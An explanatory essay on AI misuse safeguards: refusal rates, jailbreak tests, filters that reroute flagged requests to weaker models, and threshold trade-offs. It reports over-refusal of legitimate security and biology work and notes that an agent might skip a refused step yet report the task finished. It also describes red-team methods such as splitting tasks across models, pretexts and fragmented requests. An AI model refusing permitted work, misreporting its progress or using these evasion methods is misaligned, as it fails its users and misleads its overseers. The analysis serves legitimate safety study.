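Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on the API, but it gave harmful help in about 5% of cases, more often than the other three models. Requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of its gap with Opus 5, so the figure is weak evidence about exploits or pathogens. Adding Anthropic's system prompt removed more than nine-tenths of the failures. That is reassuring for claude.ai, but API customers write their own system prompts, and someone planning misuse has no reason to include Anthropic's.

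OpenAI publishes separate results for biology, again for the model alone. It also tests its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests: safety score | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests: safety score | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests: not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks refused | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
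| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra is much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on severe biology requests. It also refuses about twice as many harmless requests, 2.2% against 1.1%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. SecureBio, an outside group, found the same pattern when it tested the models together with their filters. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio's figures for harmful requests are much lower than OpenAI's, possibly because the two groups differ on what a model should refuse.

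The older models' jailbreak scores, now mostly of historical interest, are poor partly because OpenAI's attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra has since been trained against such attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that wasn't used in that training, so familiarity with the attacker doesn't fully explain Astra's improvement. But the test is a fixed list of prompts, and a real attacker can look for new ones. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company then added protections against them.

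### Disguised purposes

Safe completions reduce the benefit of hiding a harmful purpose, but they don't remove it. The model still has to recognise that an answer would be dangerous, and a respectable pretext can make that harder. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was somewhat more easily swayed than the earlier Mythos 5 by framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5.

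### Harmless-looking pieces

Refusal training works poorly against an attacker who splits a harmful project into pieces, because a model that refused each piece would also refuse ordinary educational or defensive work. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that the danger is greatest when agents work on long tasks.

Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In 10 sessions, its testers got potentially useful material by splitting up the task. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic thinks weaker models could probably have done about as well on their own. The test included Anthropic's filters, which blocked requests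 that stated the overall goal, so it doesn't show how well refusal alone would have worked.

### Long conversations and agent tasks

In a long conversation, a model has to stick to judgements it made earlier. Anthropic tests this by having another Claude model play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Without a system prompt, it did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism, although the two models' overall results were about the same.

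Repeated attempts also make a jailbreak more likely. Suppose a model withstands 99% of attempts, and someone makes 100 attempts that succeed or fail independently. The chance that the model withstands them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the effect of repetition is why OpenAI also reports a worst-case score, which counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Astra also improved on earlier models by this measure. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical reading of OpenAI's results, notes that the worst-case score is still far from 100% and concludes that a determined person will succeed in jailbreaking the model. That seems right for the model alone, which is what the score measures.

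Agents raise a further difficulty because they can do harm through their actions while everything they write looks innocent. Zhuo and colleagues point to evidence that training on single exchanges doesn't carry over well to long tasks. OpenAI has responded by also training its models to act safely in simulated working environments, some of which it builds from records of real cyber work.

### Claims of authorisation

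Refusal training can change how readily a model accepts someone's claim to have permission, but it can't give the model a way to check that claim. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and that it also cooperates somewhat more with misuse.

The 2024 models in the study by Campbell and colleagues erred in the opposite direction, by refusing legitimate requests from student defenders. When a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", the models refused 28.7% of the time if the student didn't mention authorisation and 50.0% if the student did. The researchers suggest that attackers lie about authorisation so often that models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

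Information from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, can settle what the model can't. OpenAI already uses one kind of outside information. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI says it applies to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. For those accounts, the model declines most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. This helps against people whose past behaviour looks suspicious, but it doesn't help the hospital's engineer, who needs the model to be more permissive than usual.

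### Open-weight models

Refusal training offers little protection against a determined attacker once a model is open-weight, because anyone who can download the parameters can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing.

### What refusal costs honest users

Researchers have built several benchmarks for over-refusal. Campbell and colleagues list OR-Bench, which measures only over-refusal; FORTRESS, which also measures successful jailbreaks; and CyberSecEval 2, which counts false refusals in artificial hacking challenges. On the companies' own tests, over-refusal has become rare. But reducing either harmful compliance or over-refusal can still increase the other. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in 2026, it reported that the model refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more often.

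Averages can also hide erratic behaviour. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a writer describes asking Sonnet 5 for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost religious texts. The model kept refusing, but it helped when the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates that a refusal can depend partly on luck, which may irritate a novelist and also gives someone with bad intentions another chance.

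Refusals hinder security defenders more, because defenders ordinarily use the same vocabulary as attackers. In competition data from Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms associated with attacks and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 22.7% of requests for vulnerability assessment, but no requests about reading logs, which involve few of those terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%.

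The models apparently refused requests that bore a general resemblance to harmful material, rather than simply matching a list of forbidden words. The researchers tried to predict which requests the models had refused, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based on attack-related words and mentions of authorisation scored only 0.572, while predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Reacting to a general resemblance is more sophisticated than matching keywords, but it is no more useful to defenders whose legitimate work also resembles harmful material.

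The researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, as well as outright denials, so the figures include some answers that were merely unhelpful. Newer models may also do better on the same requests. Their concern about agents is more current. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent cleaning up after a break-in might skip the refused step and still report the job finished.

Newer models are hardly better for the engineer. Under its default safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4% of defensive tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% for vetted users. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% by default. OpenAI does this deliberately, and said before the launch that it expected more friction for defenders than it ultimately wants. Over-refusal can be close to zero on a benchmark while the engineer is turned away nearly every time, because those benchmarks, like Anthropic's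 count of false positives, leave out requests such as the engineer's.

### Does refusal disarm the wrong side?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can switch to a model without safeguards or remove the refusals from an open-weight one, but a hospital's security team has to use the products the hospital has approved. Zhuo and colleagues go further, arguing that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders will have to build AI agents that can attack, to find out what attackers will do before it happens. They also point out that large-scale attacks don't need an especially good model, since they can still be profitable with a low success rate.

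Defenders of refusal training reply that permissive models would help unskilled attackers most, because experts can already write exploits themselves. Many beginners also won't know how to retrain an open-weight model or have the patience to look for a jailbreak. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because pre-release tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

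The two sides are largely describing different attackers. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind a technically sophisticated criminal who is short of labour, and such a person could strip the refusals from a model. Against that criminal, refusal matters only while the models that refuse are clearly better than the ones anyone can alter. The difference can be large because the best models improve quickly. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the test because its models had reached the top of the scale. A criminal using a model from a year earlier would lack much of that ability.

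Zhuo and colleagues would confine attacking agents to closely audited practice networks and use what they learn there to train purely defensive agents, rather than give everyone a permissive model. Their argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders capable tools, but not to remove refusals from a public model. The case for refusal is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, since hardly anyone needs instructions for making a biological weapon in order to defend against one.

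## Building a filter that sends flagged requests to a weaker model

A filter checks traffic separately, so it doesn't rely on the model's own judgement as refusal training does. Anthropic uses one for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose the hospital's security engineer asks the model for a working exploit.

### What happens to one request

As Fable 5.1 processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). They reflect what the text is about, and a probe, a very small classifier, turns them into a score. Anthropic runs a probe on all of Fable 5.1's traffic and escalates whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity.

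The probe will almost certainly flag a request for an exploit. A trained classifier, which is a separate language model, then checks the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. The engineer has noticed nothing so far. The probe might also have flagged a question about installing a patch, but the classifier should have let it through to Fable 5.1.

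Anthropic wants the filter to block exploit requests and have Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the engineer sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the engineer switches back. Switching back may trigger another block, because the original request is still part of the conversation. If the engineer turns off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead.

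The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the engineer never typed can cause a block. They also continue while the model writes. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a block comes partway through an answer, the system can keep the strong model's unfinished text and have the weaker model continue from there.

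On long tasks, the block can come late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's filter on ExploitBench in June 2026, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns (in each turn, the model acts once and sees the result). The strong model may do some useful work before it is blocked. On four other cyber tests, Anthropic found that blocking kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody there was trying to evade the filter.

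Companies that build products on Fable through its API get a refusal by default when a request is flagged. They have to request the fallback in every call, as Bricken and colleagues warn, and if they forget to add a retry button, a customer can be left with no answer.

### Training the filter from written rules

Anthropic calls its design a constitutional classifier because it is trained from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which international law controls most strictly because of their use as weapons. The developer uses a language model to generate conversations that the rules allow and conversations that they forbid, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. If the policy changes, the developer can rewrite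 the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

To train the cyber filter, Anthropic started with a set of prohibited exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then repeatedly had automated attackers generate new attacks and added those to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

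Training the probe is harder, because each label applies to a whole conversation while the probe has to give a score at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's solution. At each token *t* the probe multiplies the activations *a* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant:

*z*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

A positive score means harm is more likely than not. A harmful answer often opens like a harmless one, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. The researchers therefore made errors count most at the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the filter.

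If the score passes a threshold, the larger classifier computes its own, and the system combines the two:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a moderately alarming score of +2 and the classifier, after examining the whole exchange, gives −3. The combined score is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, which is below the threshold of 0, so the request goes through. These weights come from the version used to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic modelled Fable's cyber filter on that design but has not said whether it uses the same weights.

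Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. The probe also needs very little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### From the 2025 classifiers to the 2026 design

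The first constitutional classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to check what the user typed and another to check what the model wrote, with no probe. Anthropic reports that the pair cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which means many more refusals on a service with millions of users.

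Checking questions and answers separately also left a gap. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Anthropic's next version used a single "exchange" classifier that checks the answer together with the question. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of it, which they later replaced with the probe.

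Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about these weapons. The researchers counted a bypass as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
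| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the most convincing result. In a month of Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe escalated only about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. Anthropic puts the filter's total compute at roughly 1% of what the guarded model uses.

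The gain in robustness is less certain. The last three rows are based on two, five and one bypasses respectively, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with the probe in about 1,700 hours. But nobody in the programme had found one for the previous version either, and outside experts did find one for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

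Anthropic describes the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but when the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design for comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. None of these rates applies to Fable, because the filters in the table covered a narrow set of weapons questions. Fable's filters cover much of cybersecurity and biology, so they catch far more ordinary work.

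### OpenAI's rerouting

In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.2 as the fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI hadn't rated GPT-5.2 as High for cybersecurity, so the company already considered it safe to offer without these extra safeguards.

The main difference from Anthropic's system was that OpenAI initially applied its checks to accounts. A developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and had to join the company's trusted access scheme to get it back. Judging accounts makes it easier to catch someone who spreads an attack over many requests, because the requests may look suspicious together even if none does alone. But a mistake harms the user much more, since it also affects unrelated work, and a determined criminal can open another account. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

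OpenAI also began rerouting requests before it had a way to notify every affected user. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users that they had been moved to another model, although API customers could see in their logs which model had answered. Programmers who didn't know about the switch might not have understood why the answers had suddenly got worse.

OpenAI has also used two-stage filters for biology. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checks only whether the subject is biology, whereas their own looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic check is simpler to build and harder to fool with a pretext, but it sends more harmless requests to the second stage.

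### Choosing the fallback

When the filter works, an attacker still has whatever the fallback model can do. The protection gained is therefore the difference between the two models. It also depends on what else the attacker can use:

protection = *S* − max(*F*, *A*)

Here *S* is the strong model's success rate on some harmful task, *F* is the fallback model's, and *A* is the success rate of the attacker's best alternative.

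In the Firefox test, the model behind Fable 5.1 produced an exploit in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. In June, Anthropic recorded 8.8% for Opus 4.8 on the same test, or 22 exploits in 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 often gained control of the processor's registers but rarely finished the exploit. If the attacker has no better alternative, a fallback to Opus 4.8 lowers the attacker's success rate by 89 percentage points. A fallback to Opus 5 would lower it by only 46, which is a strong reason to keep sending cyber requests to the older model.

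The gap is much smaller for finding flaws. On the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 4.8 found a flaw at 61.5% of the entry points, against 80.0% for Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5. On CyberGym, the scores were 78.1% and 83.8%. Rerouting requests to find flaws would add little protection, which fits Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for them in source code.

Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, they went to Opus 4.8 as well, so scientists whose questions trigger the filter now get better answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about complicated work, not a measured gap like the one for exploits, so the protection in biology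 is harder to check.

The formula also shows when a fallback is weaker than it needs to be. If somebody released an open-weight model that scored 60% on the Firefox test, the protection would fall to 38 points however weak the fallback was. Sending the engineer to a model that scores 8.8% would not stop an attacker who could run the open one. Ideally, the fallback should be about as capable as the best model attackers can already get.

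### Requests that the filter misses

If the filter misses a harmful request, the strong model receives it, and the only remaining safeguard is that model's training to refuse. A miss is therefore more serious than a successful block, after which the attacker has only Opus 4.8.

Jailbreaks that get past the filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that combined fragmented requests with disguised answers on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one of them and 32.3% with the other. Either jailbreak would have left an attacker with a considerably worse model, possibly worse than the fallback. But the researchers think the large difference between the two suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

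Visible fallbacks make the search easier, since an attacker learns from each notice that an attempt has failed. But hidden fallbacks can make users distrust the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to weaken the model's help with one narrow subject, the development of frontier language models, without telling users. Many users objected because they could no longer be sure that a disappointing answer was the best the model could do. Two days later Anthropic changed this to a visible fallback. To make repeated probing more expensive, Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology filter blocks before any answer appears. It doesn't charge for those that the cyber filter blocks, where false alarms are more common.

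### Tasks divided between requests and models

An attacker can split a task into harmless-looking requests and take the resulting pieces to a weaker model with looser safeguards, which does the part the filter would have blocked.

Trajectory Labs obtained its four exploits this way. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from general or defensive material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, for Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components as separate harmless tasks, and the weaker model wrote the component that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic stresses that each success took a lot of manual work and applied only to its own task.

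This matters for the choice of fallback because the 8.8% measures Opus 4.8 working alone. With a stronger model's advice on the harmless-looking parts, Opus 4.8 might do considerably better, and the filter would then provide less than 89 points of protection. How much less depends on whether the difficult part of the task looks dangerous. In the Firefox test, the difficult part was the last stage of writing the exploit, which the filter should catch. Trajectory Labs used publicly documented flaws, so its results are little evidence of what would happen with a hard, unfamiliar flaw where a weaker model couldn't supply the missing part.

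Ordinary use can also mix models. Bricken and colleagues note that when several agents work on one job, only the agent whose request triggers a block moves to the fallback, while the others stay on Fable. This helps a programmer when only one subtask is flagged. It also means that a strong model may keep planning a job while a weaker model carries out the sensitive step, although the filter can intervene again when the strong model reads the result.

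A filter that checks only the current conversation can't detect a harmful task split across several. To help catch such attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, even for business customers. But if the attacker does the harmful part of the task with a weaker open-weight model on their own computer, Anthropic sees only the innocent part.

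### The fallback's own safeguards

Opus 4.8 also has a safety filter, which may block the request again, but it is much easier to get round than Fable's. In June, Anthropic tested both models with an automated attacker, which completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks through Fable 5 and 57% through Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so the attacker rarely failed because a model lacked the ability.

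For tasks this easy, routing offers little protection beyond Opus 4.8's own safeguards. Anthropic can tolerate this because anyone can already use Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker gains nothing by being sent there from Fable. Routing would be much less safe if the public couldn't otherwise use the fallback model, or if the developer switched off the fallback's own filter, assuming the first filter was enough.

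### When the fallback gets too strong

In June, Anthropic described the fallback as the most recent Opus model, which was then Opus 4.8. If it had followed that rule for cyber requests, releasing Opus 5 would have raised the fallback's score on the Firefox test from 8.8% to 52.4% without any change to the filter. A developer that routinely upgrades its fallback can lose half of its protection this way.

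Anthropic avoided the problem by keeping Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests. It now has to guard the newer Opus models too, so it sends flagged cyber requests from both Opus 5 and the later Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also has biology filters similar to Fable 5's, with Opus 5 as the fallback. A model can therefore be good enough to replace Fable for biology requests but still need its own fallback for exploit requests.

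This design depends heavily on one ageing model. Anthropic can't retire Opus 4.8 until it has another model that is useful in general but poor at writing exploits, and new models tend to improve at both. A fixed model can also become less safe if people find better ways to get work out of it, with improved tools or by letting it try for longer.

### How switching changes the model's behaviour

A fallback model can differ from the original in character as well as skill. Anthropic tested this on about 720 simulated conversations, in which one Claude model tried to draw out bad behaviour and another scored the results. Fable 5.1 ran with all its filters, falling back to Opus 4.8 for cyber and to Opus 5 for biology and AI research. For comparison, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without cyber filters or fallbacks, so its remaining filters could stop a conversation but not switch it to another model.

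The fallbacks made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Anthropic says this is because an older model handles the rest of the conversation, and the older models less reliably behave as the company intends. The effect on misuse is small, because the older models are also less able to give dangerous help, and scores this low mostly reflect a model's willingness to give a little assistance. The change may matter more to someone who chose Fable 5.1 partly for its better behaviour and leaves an agent working unattended for hours.

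### Is a weaker answer better than a refusal?

For most people, an answer from the weaker model is better than a refusal. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and many of the others probably concerned questions that Opus 4.8 could answer well. Refusing would also protect hardly anyone, since an attacker can select Opus 4.8 from the menu.

The claim is weakest for people whose work depends on the ability the filter removes. Anthropic tells security professionals to expect frequent fallbacks and advises against using Fable 5.1 for professional biology research. For the hospital's engineer, a weaker answer can be worse than none. If Opus 4.8 fails to produce a working exploit, the engineer may conclude that the servers are safe, even though a better model would have broken in. A refusal makes it obvious that nobody has done the test. The label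 on the answer reduces this danger if the engineer reads it and knows how much weaker Opus 4.8 is.

Users lose less when a request is sent to a weaker model than when it is refused, which also makes it easier for a developer to flag too many requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the fallback model, and acknowledged that this was broader than it wanted. Refusing all those questions would have been much harder to justify, so a developer that uses routing may end up restricting many more users than one that refuses.

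## Setting the threshold: how many harmless requests to block

The developer's choice of threshold largely determines how many harmless requests a filter blocks. The right setting depends partly on things the classifier can't measure, such as how much damage one missed request could do and how much a block harms an honest user.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explains its biology threshold with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Anthropic blocks the harmful requests and dual-use research, such as virology. It also blocks a safety margin next to the dual-use research, a band of requests that are very probably harmless. The strong model answers the remaining requests.

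The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. If Anthropic put the threshold exactly where dual-use research begins, any dual-use request that scored slightly too low would get through. An attacker could exploit this by making a request look a little more ordinary than it is.

When a developer starts blocking fewer harmless requests, users can't easily tell whether it has trained a better classifier or just moved the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through.

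### One day of traffic

Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The table compares this with what happens if the developer cuts the rate of wrong flags to 0.1%. All the figures are invented.

| | 0.5% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 99 |
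| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 100 |

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so a filter that correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99.5% of harmless ones is wrong nearly every time it flags a request. For each harmful request it catches, it also flags about 500 harmless ones.

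A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against the person who typed the request. If the company banned everyone its filter flagged, it would ban about 500 honest customers for each attacker. Its staff also couldn't read 50,000 conversations a day. Sending the request to a weaker model is a mild enough response for such slight evidence.

Catching more attackers would hardly improve these ratios, since there is only one left to catch. If the developer could catch that one only by raising the share of harmless requests it blocks from 0.1% back to 0.5%, it would block 40,000 more harmless requests a day to stop one more harmful one.

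Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the average damage if the strong model answers a harmful request, and *C* the cost to an honest user of a block. Blocking does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a block costs an honest user $1 worth of time and a harmful answer does $100 of damage on average, the developer should block requests with more than about a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful. If the average damage is $100,000, the cutoff falls to about 1 in 100,000. For biological weapons, the average damage could be much higher still, even if almost every attempt fails, and the cutoff might then be low enough to block most requests about biology.

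A fallback lowers the cutoff further because it reduces *C*. If a weaker answer costs the user only 10 cents, the developer should block even requests that are a tenth as likely to be harmful.

But the formula can't give us an actual threshold, because nobody knows *H* for a biological weapon even roughly, and no classifier can reliably distinguish a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful from one with a 1 in a million chance. Information about the user helps more, because a long record of ordinary work lowers *p* before the classifier evaluates the request. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by using "account trust signals".

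### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It does not follow that the filter blocks up to 5% of requests, or that it is wrong up to 5% of the time.

A session can contain many requests, so the share of sessions interrupted can be much higher than the share of requests flagged. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, each independently of the others. The chance that a session of 50 harmless requests passes without a flag is 0.999^50, or about 95%, so the filter interrupts about 5% of these sessions. If it flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, it would interrupt about 22% of these sessions.

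The figure isn't a false-positive rate either, because it includes sessions in which the filter was right and sessions in which someone asked for dual-use help that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

One flag can also affect many requests. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If a company has turned on automatic fallback through the API, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. In the example above, if the flag comes halfway through a session on average and the user never switches back, the weaker model answers about 2.5% of all requests, or 25 times the share that the filter flagged.

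In practice, flags cluster among certain users. A virologist may trigger the filter every day and an accountant never, so an average of 5% could mean that every user loses one session in 20 or that one user in 20 loses every session. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 show how uneven the effect can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks carried out by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 completed those attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5 (the same model without those safeguards) scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The fallback affected about a fifth of the attempts, but Fable 5 lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. The score differences are small, so some of this loss may be due to chance.

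On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, the safeguards made almost no difference (80.0% against 80.3%). But Anthropic gave no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block the task itself. Safeguards with a small average effect can still block the work of someone who does this for a living.

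### The biology filter from June to August

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. The company said it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Plainly harmless questions sometimes triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out that week, Fable answered the question normally. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks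 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic took about two months to fix the classifier, though it had fixed one silly example within days. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the permitted uses of biology in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and then retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the new version had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. The change reached customers using Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services a little later.

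The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% reduction is in all fallbacks, including those Anthropic intends. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks and the new one causes 150. If 100 of these, before and after, were dual-use requests that Anthropic means to block, then mistaken blocks fell from 900 to 50, a reduction of 94%. A patient asking about a blood test could therefore see a reduction of more than 85%, while a toxicologist who mostly makes dual-use requests could see almost none.

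Some of the drop could also come from letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic attributes the drop to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions, and says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't judge how much protection it gave up, if any. Developers can also tighten thresholds, as Anthropic did with Fable's cyber classifier in July.

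### Who bears the cost of a broad filter

The main argument for starting with a broad filter is that people who never ask about the filtered subject get the model sooner. If Anthropic had waited for the August classifier, programmers and lawyers would have had to wait too. Building that classifier might also have taken longer without a public launch, because user reports and stored traffic help the company find its false positives.

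The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users who complain that they get Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases are comparing Fable with a perfect filter that nobody has built, when the practical alternative was getting Opus 4.8 all of the time. Opus 4.8 was still on sale, so even a biologist was no worse off than before Fable's release.

That is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic took something away, but a less convincing defence of the threshold itself. Anthropic could also have launched with a somewhat narrower filter and let more dangerous requests through. It is hard to know how dangerous that would have been. But if the August filter is safe enough for the same model, most of the biology blocks in June protected nobody, and users put up with them because the better classifier wasn't ready.

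Those blocks mostly hurt scientists, who missed the benefits described in Anthropic's launch post. With Mythos 5, the company's own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and in blind comparisons its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reporting these figures, but it was also the one sending biologists to an Opus model. It calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, which suggests that it may have delayed access in the field where access would have done the most good. It planned to give vetted biologists access, starting with a small number.

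So the broad filter was probably a reasonable way to launch, as long as it was temporary. The case for it weakens with every month that the same researchers are still waiting, because the early release has already brought its benefit and the harm to them keeps growing.

### What a blocked user can do next

The harm from a false positive depends on what the user finds out about it. A developer can refuse the request, send it to a weaker model and tell the user, or weaken the answer in secret.

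| | What the user gets | What the user knows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The request failed, and often why | Reword it, report a mistake or try another product |
| Announced downgrade | A weaker model's answer | Which model wrote it | Use the answer with suitable caution, or do any of the above |
| Hidden downgrade | An answer worse than the strong model could give | Nothing | Guess |

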